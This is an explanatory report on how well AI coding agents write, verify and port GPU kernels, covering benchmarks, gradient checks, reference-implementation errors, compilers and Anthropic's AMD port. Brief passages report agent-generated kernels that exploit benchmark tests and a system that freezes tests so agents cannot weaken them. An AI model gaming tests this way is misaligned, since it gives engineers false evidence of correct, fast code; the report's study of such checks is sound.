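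A very large speedup can be real. One of the operations reported to run more than 50 times faster was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. For n-by-n matrices, treating it as a full matrix takes about n³ multiplications, while skipping the zeros takes n². ReLU offers no such saving, because PyTorch's version already reads and writes each number only once.

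Later benchmarks closed many of these gaps. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which the Sakana researchers released in September 2025, supplements the usual numerical tests with language models that read the code. The KernelBench team released a version with larger inputs drawn from several distributions. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after their stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six kernels, four of which turned out to exploit the test. Few cheats of the kinds these reviewers could recognise had therefore survived. When the researchers left the test inputs out of the prompt, the newly generated kernels no longer contained those four exploits.

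### Why training is harder to check

Most of these tests cover only the forward pass, the calculation that turns inputs into outputs. Serving a model needs nothing more. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes gradients for the inputs as well as the parameters. For a matrix multiplication Y = XW, the backward pass must compute

gradient for X = G Wᵀ, and gradient for W = Xᵀ G,

where G is the gradient of the error with respect to Y. The gradient for W adds up contributions from every token in the batch, so there can be millions of terms to round.

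An engineer can compare a fast kernel's gradients with those that the framework derives from the slow reference. The engineer can also estimate a gradient without any gradient code, by moving a single parameter w up and down by a small amount h and computing (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / (2h), where L is the error. The result should match the kernel's gradient for w. Engineers use 64-bit numbers for this check and keep the inputs small because it is slow.

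Passing such checks once does not guarantee a good training run. Suppose each step adds an error of size ε to a parameter. After 100,000 steps, errors in random directions partly cancel and come to about 316ε (ε times the square root of 100,000), while errors that always point the same way come to 100,000ε. Training corrects some of this drift because each gradient is computed from the current parameters, but a tolerance test on a single call cannot distinguish the two kinds of error. In 2025, Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao traced a sudden breakdown in low-precision training with FlashAttention partly to rounding errors that were consistently biased in one direction.

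There is little public evidence on backward passes that agents wrote by themselves. The AI CUDA Engineer did not compute gradients, and KernelBench-Verified covers only inference, but the Sakana researchers' follow-up includes a prompt that asks for backward kernels. The clearest success is the attention kernel from the JustGoal experiments, where Claude Fable 5.1 beat FlashAttention-4 at computing gradients. But this was a single kernel, and many people have already implemented gradients for attention.

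The best evidence from a full training system is a kernel that people designed and agents helped write. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes this kernel, which the company Cursor uses to train its coding model on tens of thousands of GPUs. It handles the forward and backward passes of a mixture-of-experts layer, including the communication between chips, and it raised training speed by 41% in a test on 512 GPUs. The agents helped a very small team write it much faster.

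Several of the team's choices concern numerical errors. The kernel adds up the weight gradients over all tokens at once, which reduces instability. Most of the layer runs in 8-bit precision, but one part stays in 16-bit because 8-bit affected training. Operations run in a fixed order, so the same input always gives exactly the same output. An agent scored only on speed and a loose error tolerance would have little reason to make these choices.

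Even experts can write weak backward kernels for newer architectures. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that the official backward kernel for the Mamba-3 architecture fails to compile at some settings. The replacement kernels compile at all of them but run at only 0.22 to 0.36 times the official kernel's speed.

### Tests closer to real work

Engineers also need to know whether agents can write the kernels that a real service spends its time on. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark built from records of Alibaba's serving clusters, which have more than 10,000 accelerators. It contains 30 operations at 440 combinations of dimensions. The benchmark weights each operation by its share of serving time, so the main attention operation carries 36% of the weight.

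The score compares a kernel with the chip's physical limit instead of with other software. If an operation needs F arithmetic operations and must move M bytes, on a chip that does P operations and moves B bytes per second, the shortest possible time is

T_min = max(F / P, M / B),

and a kernel that takes time T scores T_min / T. A kernel has to match the reference on five sets of random inputs. The tolerances are loose, at 0.01 plus 5% of the correct value.

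In July 2026 Yang and colleagues reported results for six models working as coding agents on an unnamed non-Nvidia chip. The models were asked to write kernels in FlyDSL, a language they had hardly seen in training. The last column below compares the speed of the correct kernels with that of the kernels Alibaba actually used, for the median operation.

| Model | Correct | Running time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted score | Speed relative to production |
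|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99× |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85× |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19× |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12× |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33× |

The weighted scores are low mainly because the models did badly on operations limited by arithmetic, which include the heaviest ones. Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the physical limit on operations limited by memory, but 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic.

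Qwen3.7-Max got 23 of the 30 operations fully right, but the third column shows that its own FlyDSL code did most of the computation in only 11. In many other cases it called PyTorch's attention function or one of the chip maker's ready-made kernels. That can be sensible in a working service, but a new architecture's unfamiliar operations have no ready-made kernels to call, so the correctness rates are too optimistic for a rebuild.

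Of the 683 failures across all six models, 53% never compiled and 38% ran normally but returned wrong numbers. Most of the rest were too slow. The hardest operation was a mixture-of-experts layer in 8-bit numbers, where only 22% of attempts succeeded. Results improved considerably with a better harness, which Yang and colleagues built by combining profiling with a library of optimisation advice. In a case study, kernels generated with it outperformed Alibaba's hand-tuned versions of two attention operations.

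KernelBenchX, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, covers 176 tasks in 15 categories and compares five methods of generating kernels. The kind of task mattered more than the method. All five methods consistently solved the mathematical functions, but all five failed on 72% of the tasks that join several operations. None produced a correct kernel in 30 attempts at quantisation, the conversion of numbers to a less precise format. That fits the Alibaba results, where combining low precision with another operation was also hard. Of the correct kernels, 46.6% were slower than ordinary PyTorch.

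Repeated revision in KernelBenchX raised the share of kernels that compiled from 52% to 69%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. The average fell because it now included the newly repaired kernels, which were slower than those that had been correct from the start.

Writing a kernel with no earlier version to work from was harder still in *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from real AI frameworks. On its 11 such tasks, only 20% of the generated kernels passed all their unit tests, and the average success rate under the benchmark's full criteria was about 5.5%. All of these figures depend on the model and the harness, and the agents of late 2026 are stronger than most of those tested here. The percentages will probably go out of date sooner than the pattern of failures.

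A correct, fast kernel may still use too much memory. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. In a large model, the extra memory can force a smaller batch or stop the program from running.

### Generated kernels in real systems

Companies have nevertheless begun to use agent-written kernels. The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source serving programs, have merged changes from Kernel-Smith, an evolutionary system that Du and colleagues published in March 2026. Baseten runs models for other companies, and its *Agentic kernels in production* describes a framework that generates kernels and checks them inside its serving software. The company reports that latency fell by 42.3% for one image model and 15.2% for another, but that a language model produced only 5.5% more tokens per second.

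For Databricks' Proteus, Li and colleagues report tests of individual kernels but not their use in a live service. On parts of the language model Qwen 3.5 122B, the kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM. Some are fast because they were built for one set of dimensions, so a service has to choose the right kernel for each request. The team found that checking kernels limited its progress more than writing them did. Agents could draft many kernels in parallel, but each one needed repeated tests on a real GPU with nothing else running.

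Together AI, which sells access to open models, launched Together Compiler on 4 November 2026. The company's *Polymorphic Inference* presents it as a way for agents to keep live services tuned as models, traffic and chips change. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the system produced 2,118 tokens per second for one small model on Nvidia's B200, compared with 1,649 for the company's best hand-written kernels.

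*GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that an engineer must approve every change before it goes live. The company aims to deliver faster kernels within 24 hours of a new open model's release, so the review can't usually take long. It hasn't published what the engineers look at, so it's hard to judge how much their approval adds to the automated tests. Reading the code line by line would be slow, and a bug like the running sum that stops at 256 is easy to miss that way.

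### When the reference may be wrong

All of these checks rely on a correct reference implementation. Yang and colleagues could make sure each reference was correct by comparing it with a kernel that Alibaba already ran in production, but the inventors of a new architecture have no such kernel.

Reference programs sometimes contain mistakes, even in well-known benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose reference programs return zero for every input, so a kernel that wrote only zeros would be counted as correct. KernelBench had been public for more than a year by then, and many research groups had used it.

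In a new architecture the mistake could be more subtle. Suppose the design keeps a running summary s of the text, and the intended update for each token x is

s ← a × s + x,

where a is a number below 1 that makes old information fade. If the reference computes a × (s + x) instead, the new token fades too early. Agents will reproduce the error faithfully in every kernel, and every comparison with the reference will pass. The model might still learn, only somewhat worse than it should, and the researchers could take this for a weakness of the architecture.

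Some checks don't depend on the reference implementation being correct. Two people or agents can each write a reference from the mathematical description and compare the results, though two copies of the same model may misread an unclear sentence in the same way. In a model that processes text from left to right, changing a later word must not alter the output for earlier ones. Small training runs show whether the model can learn an easy task, such as copying a string. The nudging test for gradients wouldn't catch a mistake in the reference, since the gradients would correctly match the wrong formula.

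In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) describe a milder version of this problem at Stanford. Because agents could write GPU code directly, Sul and Ré could drop a software layer that people had needed to manage the code's complexity. They kept the reference implementations, the numerical tolerances and their own sense of what a good profile looks like. They argue that the approach doesn't apply in fields where nobody knows what to check the results against.

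An architecture's inventors can state its arithmetic exactly, so they can check most of its kernels against that definition. But they don't know in advance how well the full model should perform, so they lack the figure that would expose a mistake in the formula itself. Once someone finds the mistake, agents may be able to correct the kernels in hours or days, but finding it could take several training runs.

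## Whether agents can handle operations and chips they have not seen

Coding agents learned to write kernels partly from published code, and much of that code implements attention and matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. When Claude Fable 5.1 beat FlashAttention-4, engineers had been explaining attention in papers and open repositories for four years. A new architecture may need operations with few or no published examples. If agents succeed mainly by recalling code they have seen, they will help least with the newest parts of a rebuild.

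A kernel can be unfamiliar in three ways:

- **A new combination of known operations.** The architecture uses ordinary steps such as multiplication and normalisation, but joins them in an order that no library covers.
- **A new operation on a known chip.** A fast version may depend on a mathematical rearrangement that nobody has published, as attention once did.
- **A new chip or instruction set.** The agent knows the operation, but has seen little or no code for the chip.

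A rebuild for existing accelerators mostly involves new combinations and new operations, but experiments on unfamiliar chips are still useful because they show how well an agent works from documentation instead of examples.

### New combinations

Compilers already join common sequences of operations, but PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* says they have difficulty with cases such as unusual operations and programs whose path depends on the data. For example, a model might run a block of operations only when the sum of its inputs is positive. A compiler that traces one run of the program records only the path taken in that run. KernelFalcon leaves the condition in Python, has agents write kernels for the operations inside it, and tests each kernel before testing the assembled model. It produced correct code for every KernelBench task, including the complete models, but the agents wrote their own tests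 and the post gives no speeds.

Those tasks are public and consist of familiar parts. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, tested more directly whether a model was relying on memory. They had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels into PTX, Nvidia's low-level language. Some of the kernels were randomly generated programs of about 150 lines that implemented no recognisable algorithm, and the model translated every one correctly. It also followed the code in each kernel designed to mislead it. One of these looked like matrix multiplication but subtracted each product instead of adding it. Another was called ReLU, had comments asking for a different function, and computed something the model could learn only by reading the code.

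A current model can translate arithmetic it has never seen. Testing whether it can make that arithmetic run fast is harder, because a random program has no expert-written version to compare with.

### From an expert's idea to a fast kernel

To make a new operation fast, someone has to find a better way to organise the computation and then make it work well on the chip. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two steps in *D2K-BENCH*, a benchmark they released in October. It has 26 tasks for Nvidia's B200, and for each one experts had already reduced the arithmetic or the memory traffic by changing the algorithm or the flow of data.

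Each agent attempted every task twice, with up to 350 turns per attempt. In one attempt it had only the task description and a slow reference implementation. In the other it also had a written explanation of the expert's design, covering the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but not the expert's code.

One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. It starts with a wide matrix X, for example 4,096 by 11,008, and repeats these steps five times with different constants a, b and c:

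R = XXᵀ

P = aI + bR + cR²

X ← PX

Done directly, each round needs two multiplications involving the wide matrix, or ten in all. But multiplying X by P₀ and then by P₁ gives the same result as multiplying it once by Q = P₁P₀. The next R can also be computed without the new X, because (PX)(PX)ᵀ = PRPᵀ. Most of the work can therefore be done on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The expert's design needs only four multiplications involving the wide matrix, including one that recomputes R partway through to limit rounding errors.

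The table gives the results for all 26 tasks. Speeds are relative to the first correct kernels from Claude Fable 5, and a task without a valid kernel counts as 0.5. The last column scores a design that each model wrote in a separate run, without guidance or code.

| Model | Correct, no guidance | Speed, no guidance | Correct, guided | Speed, guided | Own design, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
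| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 2.68× | 26 | 3.33× | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38× | 26 | 2.31× | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31× | 26 | 2.01× | 72 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 1.18× | 25 | 1.34× | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1.16× | 25 | 1.38× | 63 |
| Expert kernels | 26 | 2.33× | 26 | 2.33× | – |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 15% faster than the experts' even without guidance. Without guidance, Opus 4.8's kernels reached only 59% of the speed of the experts' kernels, but they almost matched that speed once the model had the design.

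GPT-5.6 Sol's designs scored nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra's, but its unguided kernels were half as fast, so the difference between the two models seems to lie mostly in implementation. Design ideas also matter, since when Li and colleagues added the guidance one level at a time for the three strongest models, the algorithm gave the largest gain on average. GPT-6 Astra got most of its improvement from that level, while the other two gained more from the low-level techniques than from the advice on moving data. Even when given the whole design, GPT-6 Astra wrote code that scored 79 out of 100 for how fully it implemented the design.

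A language model assigned the design and code scores by comparing the work with the expert's, so small differences between scores mean little. Many of the tasks come from open projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, and the models may have seen similar code in training. The inventors of a new architecture would have no finished expert kernel to draw guidance from, but they would understand the mathematics best and could probably supply at least part of the algorithm.

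Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Opus 4.8 used about $632 of computing for all 26 tasks without guidance (roughly $24 per task) and $820 with it (roughly $32 per task).

The Muon task also exposed a problem with measuring kernels against a chip's physical limit. Li and colleagues calculated the minimum time from the reference program, and some kernels beat it by doing less arithmetic. A kernel for a new operation might therefore appear close to the limit but still be several times slower than one that uses a better algorithm.

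### Kernels for models other than the transformer

The closest public tests of a rebuild use kernels for architectures without ordinary attention, such as Mamba. Costa and colleagues included two kernels from Mamba-2, the 2024 redesign of Mamba. Starting from the official Triton code, GPT-6 Astra produced versions that ran 1.07 and 1.10 times as fast, while its version of FlashAttention ran 1.37 times as fast as the Triton one. The Mamba-2 gains may have been smaller because there was little room for improvement, rather than because the model handles Mamba-2 less well. Several other kernels that spend most of their time moving data also stayed close to Triton's speed.

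*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain for Gated DeltaNet, the operation from the MLSys contest. MaxKernel is Google's agent system for writing TPU kernels, and its kernels cut the combined time for a forward and backward pass from 84.5 to 18.0 milliseconds. The forward pass alone fell from 17.1 to 10.5 milliseconds, so most of the saving must have come from the backward pass. This is one of the few public cases of generated kernels speeding up gradient computation for a non-transformer operation.

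The comparison was with ordinary JAX code, and an expert might have achieved a similar gain. For Mamba-2's forward pass, the gain was only 1.10 times. MaxKernel has a mode in which a person reviews every step, and the paper doesn't specify which mode produced these kernels.

Along with the contest kernels, these results suggest that agents can already do much of the kernel work for this family of architectures. But researchers had published papers and working code for both designs well before these experiments. A stricter test would use an architecture invented after the model's training data ended and give the agent only the equations and a slow reference implementation.

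### Google's TPUs

TPUs are well established, but there is much less public low-level code for them than for Nvidia's chips. Most users rely on Google's XLA compiler, and specialists write kernels in a language called Pallas. *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 TPU tasks. Seventeen come from real language models and other large systems, including Mamba-2, and the other 33 are joined sequences of operations adapted from KernelBench.

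MaxKernel divides the work among agents that plan, write, test, tune and profile. It creates the tests before it starts and then freezes them, so the agents can't weaken a test to pass it. Wang and colleagues let the system search TPU documentation but not hand-tuned kernels. All their experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the model wrote 100 independent attempts per task without feedback, it solved only 10 of the 50 tasks. A single agent run with five rounds of revision typically solved 48. The best results from five such runs solved all 50 and beat XLA on 34. The average speedup over XLA was 1.62 times, counting any slower kernel as a tie. The correctness checks were fairly loose, with tolerances of 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for a few.

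Eight of the tasks come with kernels that experts had tuned by hand. On these tasks, MaxKernel's best-of-five kernels averaged 2.69 times XLA's speed, and the experts' kernels averaged 2.43 times. MaxKernel's were clearly faster than the experts' on four tasks, equal on one and slower on three. The worst result was on ragged paged attention, which handles requests of different lengths whose caches are scattered across memory. The expert's kernel ran at 4.65 times XLA's speed, and the agents' ran at 1.42 times. Irregular operations like this have many special cases that a general plan for dividing up the work doesn't cover.

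Documentation made a large difference for a weaker model. In *JAXBench*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 32 of the 50 tasks by repeated revision, and 48 when it also had documentation for the chip. The share of attempts that were correct rose from 5.8% to 37.3%. Much of the model's initial difficulty therefore came from missing information, which a chip maker can supply.

### Unfamiliar instruction sets

An agent has the least to draw on when a chip has its own instruction set, the list of basic commands the chip can carry out. In *KernelCraft*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on three emerging accelerators. One was PLENA, a research design that the team ran in a simulator. The others were an AMD NPU, which has its own instructions, and Google's Coral NPU, which builds on an open standard called RISC-V. The agents wrote assembly code, so they chose every instruction themselves.

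Each prompt described the task, the instructions, the memory layout and the hardware. This took about 15,100 tokens for PLENA, 5,500 for the AMD chip and 5,300 for Coral. The agents could search the documentation, check their syntax, run the code and compare its output with the right answer. They saw no example kernels, except for a matrix multiplication on the AMD chip, where documentation was scarce. They had up to 15 rounds for a single operation, 20 for a combination such as attention, and 25 for a complete block of a model.

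The table gives the share of attempts that produced a correct kernel.

| Model | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Success rates fell quickly as the tasks grew. On PLENA, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 single operations and 19 of 40 combinations, but none of the 10 complete blocks. Across all models and chips, only one attempt at a complete block succeeded.

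The 20-round limit probably explains some of the failures. GPT-5.2 averaged 18 to 19 rounds on the four combinations for which Nie and colleagues report this figure. It needed fewer on simpler work, such as PLENA's matrix multiplication, for which it tested its code about six times on average.

A separate test shows that familiarity helps. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 solved all ten tasks, producing its first correct version after 3 to 12 rounds. Removing the description of the instruction set made no difference, presumably because the model had learned it in training. On PLENA, one worked example of attention raised its success on a related kind of attention from one attempt in five to four in five. Among the supporting documents, the description of the memory layout mattered most.

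Correct kernels were often competitive in speed with those from the chip's own compiler. On the AMD chip, they mostly stayed within about 15% of the compiler's speed. On PLENA, normalisation kernels were up to 1.22 times as fast as the compiler's, but some simple operations fell to about 0.64 times its speed on larger inputs. The largest speedup was 7.9 times, for a block of an image model on Coral. The compiler's version kept converting between whole numbers and decimals inside its innermost loop. The agent avoided this by rearranging the calculation to use whole numbers throughout.

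That gain reflects the slowness of the compiler's code as much as the agent's ability. When Nie and colleagues compared one kernel with code from Coral's own engineers, the agent's version was much slower. For the smallest input, the expert's kernel took 33,327 cycles, the agent's 269,239 and the compiler's 673,098. For the largest, the agent's kernel took twice as long as the compiler's and 63 times as long as the expert's.

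These models are several generations old, and newer ones are considerably better at low-level code. Costa and colleagues had several models translate the same matrix multiplication into PTX. GPT-5.4's code ran at 0.73 times the speed of the Triton compiler's code, GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.97 times and GPT-6 Astra's at 1.00 times. PTX has years of published examples, though, so those gains may not fully carry over to a chip like PLENA. A lab rebuilding for a new architecture can avoid the problem by staying on chips it already uses.

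### Compilers or agents

Improving the compiler is an alternative to tuning each kernel separately for a new architecture. A better compiler would speed up many operations at once, including ones that researchers haven't invented yet. It would also produce code in seconds or less, which matters while the inventors are still changing the design every day.

In *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, Klaiber (2026) argues that language models should use compilers the way they already use video-encoding software. A conventional program can plan a chip's memory in milliseconds, while a language model performs billions of operations for each token it generates. The model is also less predictable and harder to verify. Klaiber expects models to run existing compilers, learn from the results and write parts of new ones, including support for new hardware.

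KernelCraft contains a small example of such work. An agent revised a template in PLENA's compiler and removed 94.5% of its instructions, mostly by replacing repeated code with hardware loops. The result was only 2.9% faster, so most of the removed instructions had taken little time to run.

Costa and colleagues tested the opposite approach. They replaced the part of the Triton compiler that turns a kernel into PTX with GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the PTX and revised it using test results and profiles. Its code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's across twelve common kernels tested on three generations of Nvidia chips and ten kernels from recent papers tested on the B200. The best result was for a model that stores weight changes as single bits. Triton's version unpacked the bits in a separate step, while GPT-6 Astra's code fed them directly into the chip's matrix units. The worst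 result was for a 16-bit matrix multiplication on the older H100.

Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 each to produce, while convolutions and matrix multiplications cost about $5 to $12. These low costs answer much of Klaiber's objection about expense when a kernel will run for weeks. Even at $15 each, 100 kernels would cost $1,500, which is negligible compared with the cost of a large training run. But each of these kernels works only for fixed dimensions on one type of chip, and a researcher who wants to try 50 variations in an afternoon still needs a compiler.

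Verification is a harder problem. Costa and colleagues repeated some of the work with Volta, a program that tries to prove that two kernels compute the same thing. Volta didn't support many of the newest instructions, so GPT-6 Astra had to avoid them. Its matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and its FlashAttention from 1.37 to 0.78 times.

The team then extended Volta to cover more of the hardware. The extended version could verify the unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones, including both from Mamba-2. The extension also increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and a mistake in that code could let an incorrect kernel pass. Volta treats numbers as exact, so it can't detect the rounding errors that sometimes spoil training.

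The developers of TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, see verification as a reason to keep a compiler beneath the agents. In November, they argued that each step of an agent's search takes time and tokens, and that without shared tools each agent would have to rebuild the same machinery (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*). They also argued that a common intermediate representation, the form a program takes between source code and chip instructions, could support checks on memory access and on the order in which threads run. The developers have also defined their own representation in the proof checker Lean. They suggest that "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", only the infrastructure for understanding and checking programs.

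Apache TVM's developers have an interest in this conclusion, since they are building such a system. Their *Overview* presents a new kernel language, TIRx, as a basis for both expert-written and agent-generated kernels. In TIRx the programmer controls the hardware directly but still describes the data in blocks that the compiler can analyse. Apache TVM (2026) concedes that languages which hide more of the hardware, such as Triton, work well for mature kernels on mature chips. That concession does not cover a new architecture's central operation, because its kernel is not yet mature.

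Together AI had the opposite experience with Together Compiler. According to Barber, its engineers expected an intermediate representation to help agents understand a large serving program, because the agents were spending about 20% of their time reading source files. But the representation couldn't express some of the optimisations, and agents with full access to the source code eventually produced faster programs. Giving agents a library of background knowledge reduced the speedup by 25–31% for the same working time, and strategies written by experts did worse than a one-line request to make the program fast.

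That seems to conflict with the results from JAXBench and D2K-Bench, where written help improved the kernels. The kind of help may explain the difference. TPU documentation gave Gemini 3 Flash facts it lacked, and D2K-Bench's guidance described a good design for one specific operation. General advice about a familiar chip may only take up an agent's time. For a new architecture, a few pages on the mathematics from its inventors are probably more useful than a large manual on GPU programming.

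Sul and Ré go further than Together AI and predict that special languages for GPU programming will fall out of use. In 2025, they needed a couple of months to remove the deadlocks and timing errors from one large kernel, even with the software layer they have since dropped. Barber, who works on machine-learning infrastructure at Meta, thinks it is too early to choose a winner and sees compilers splitting into separate tools that agents can use as needed.

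OpenAI has already started to adapt Triton in this direction. The compiler used to combine a multiplication and a following addition automatically, which changed the rounding. With help from its Codex agent, OpenAI removed that rule and wrote the combined instruction explicitly into its own kernels wherever they had relied on it. A small edit to a kernel is now less likely to change its speed or numerical results unexpectedly, so an agent can tell more easily which of its edits caused an effect. OpenAI didn't update other companies' kernels, and Barber describes some hurried searches through their code after OpenAI announced that it had already made the change.

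## Moving working software to another chip or framework

A port moves working software to another chip or framework without changing what it computes. Labs that own several kinds of accelerator need ports constantly. A lab with a new architecture would also need them once its architecture worked on one chip. Some of the largest time savings that companies have reported from coding agents come from porting.

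### The steps of a port

Engineers begin with the code that runs only on the old chip. In a move from Nvidia to AMD, tools convert much of it automatically, because AMD's HIP language closely resembles Nvidia's CUDA. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's process, in which translation tools turn the CUDA code into HIP, and coding agents then compile the result, read the error messages and fix the code until it builds. When a CUDA library has no AMD counterpart, the agents can write a shim, a small program that offers the same functions.

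The data may also need a different layout in memory. PyTorch normally stores an image one colour channel at a time, while JAX keeps all the channels of a pixel together. In an image with C channels, height H and width W, the value of channel c at row h and column w is at position

c × H × W + h × W + w in PyTorch, and h × W × C + w × C + c in JAX.

In a 224-by-224 colour image, the green value of the top-left pixel is at position 50,176 in one layout and position 1 in the other. A program that uses the wrong layout reads the right number of values from the wrong positions, and it may run without an error message.

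Chips also group their threads differently. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the AMD chips that Meta used run them in groups of 64. A kernel that sums a group's numbers by repeatedly adding one half to the other needs five steps for 32 threads and six for 64. A port that keeps five steps can leave half the numbers out of the sum.

Once the port runs, engineers give it and the original the same inputs and weights and compare the outputs, allowing for rounding differences. Then they have to recover the speed, because a kernel designed around one chip's caches is often slow on another.

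Agents suit porting software because the original program completely specifies the result. An agent can run the original on any input and record the final output and the output of each layer. If a port of a 60-layer model gives a wrong answer, the agent can find the first layer whose output differs from the original's and start debugging there. The original also provides a speed to aim for.

### Anthropic's three-day port

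The strongest claim comes from Anthropic's presentations to investors in November 2026, before its share offering. According to Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview helped Anthropic move prompt processing for one internal model to AMD's MI355X and reach a usable speed in about three days. Anthropic compared this with 6 to 12 months by earlier methods. Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernel code, with little human intervention. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) reports the same claim in English.

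Taken literally, those figures mean porting was 60 to 120 times faster. According to a footnote in the presentation, however, the result covers only prompt processing for a single model and excludes training, the full inference process and complete performance tuning.

All the tokens in a prompt are available at once, so processing them is mostly big matrix multiplications. Writing the reply one token at a time depends much more on memory speed and on the cache of earlier results, and a service has to do both. The 6 to 12 months may refer to a larger job. Sina describes the usual effort as dozens of engineers spending months to adopt a new chip platform, which involves more than one stage of one model. Sina also gives no speed, so it is unclear how good "usable" was.

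Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, had told a similar story at an AMD event in July. *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (Fierce Network, 2026) reports that a single engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend. Brown described a graph in which the performance of "our leading model" kept rising until the engineer came back. Anthropic had declined AMD's offer of engineering help. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes the task as getting Anthropic's internal inference software to work on AMD hardware.

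Brown and the investor presentation were probably describing the same work. The chip is the same, a weekend is close to three days, and people did very little in either account. But neither account refers to the other. Brown didn't name the Claude model that did the porting, and he spoke of Anthropic's leading model, while the presentation mentions only an internal one. If it was the same work, the footnote matters even more, because people could easily take Brown's version to mean that Claude ported the whole serving system.

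Both companies gain if people believe that leaving Nvidia is easy. In the same week as Brown's talk, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips, and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But a company that misleads investors during a share offering takes a legal risk, which is a reason to trust the November version more than the July one.

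Anthropic will have to repeat some of this work soon. It plans to deploy the MI455X, which Shan and colleagues point out has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels. Such a change is a good reason to stay with the old supplier when a port takes dozens of engineers several months, but it matters much less if each port takes a few days.

### Quick ports and release-day support

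*The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* (Zuhair, January 2026) reports that a Reddit user had Claude Code port a complete CUDA backend, the part of a program that runs on Nvidia's GPUs, to AMD's ROCm platform in even less time, 30 minutes. The only problem the user mentioned was a difference in data layout.

The user didn't specify the codebase or report how fast the ported code ran. Zuhair notes that simple code is easy to move because ROCm imitates much of CUDA. Zuhair expects more trouble with large, interconnected codebases and with kernels tuned for particular caches. AMD's tools could already translate much CUDA code without a language model, so this case adds little evidence about how much agents speed up porting.

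Supporting new open models on the day they are released is a more demanding test. These models often contain operations that existing serving software doesn't have, so the work resembles a small rebuild as well as a port. Shan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis run InferenceX, a public benchmark of serving speed. They start a separate agent for each combination of model, serving program and chip. The agent fetches the published settings, connects the model to the benchmark and starts the tests. It can also log in to the machine and watch the results. If the serving program fails, the agent looks for the cause in the source code, then either tries a fix or asks a person.

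The fixes are mostly small and specific. One repaired a fused kernel that failed at the layer size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another corrected a check on the cache that chips pass to each other when they run MiniMax M3, which uses its own form of sparse attention. Shan and colleagues say a team of two and a half engineers could not have worked this quickly three to six months earlier. They also say that their own agents needed some guidance, and that engineers at AMD, Nvidia and the companies behind the serving programs did the hardest parts.

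Features that work separately can still fail together. Until March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when separate groups of AMD chips handled prompts and replies, but almost zero when engineers also turned on a particular way of dividing attention among the chips. Ten features that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so testing each feature alone leaves most combinations untested. AMD is also short of chips for such tests.

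### From running to running well

MiniMax M3 on the MI355X shows how much slower a first working version can be than later ones. The table gives output tokens per second per chip at several stages, as reported in vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck*, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000.

| Weights and final layout | Requests at once | First version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
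| 8-bit, four chips | 32 | 109.1 | 342.4 | 3.14× |
| 8-bit, four chips | 128 | 297.8 | 623.7 | 2.09× |
| 4-bit, four chips | 128 | 212.1 | 716.8 | 3.38× |
| 4-bit, two chips | 128 | 212.1 | 943.5 | 4.45× |

The largest gain includes the effect of changing the layout from four chips in the first version to two in the last. When the layout stays the same, the gains range from about 2 to 3.4 times.

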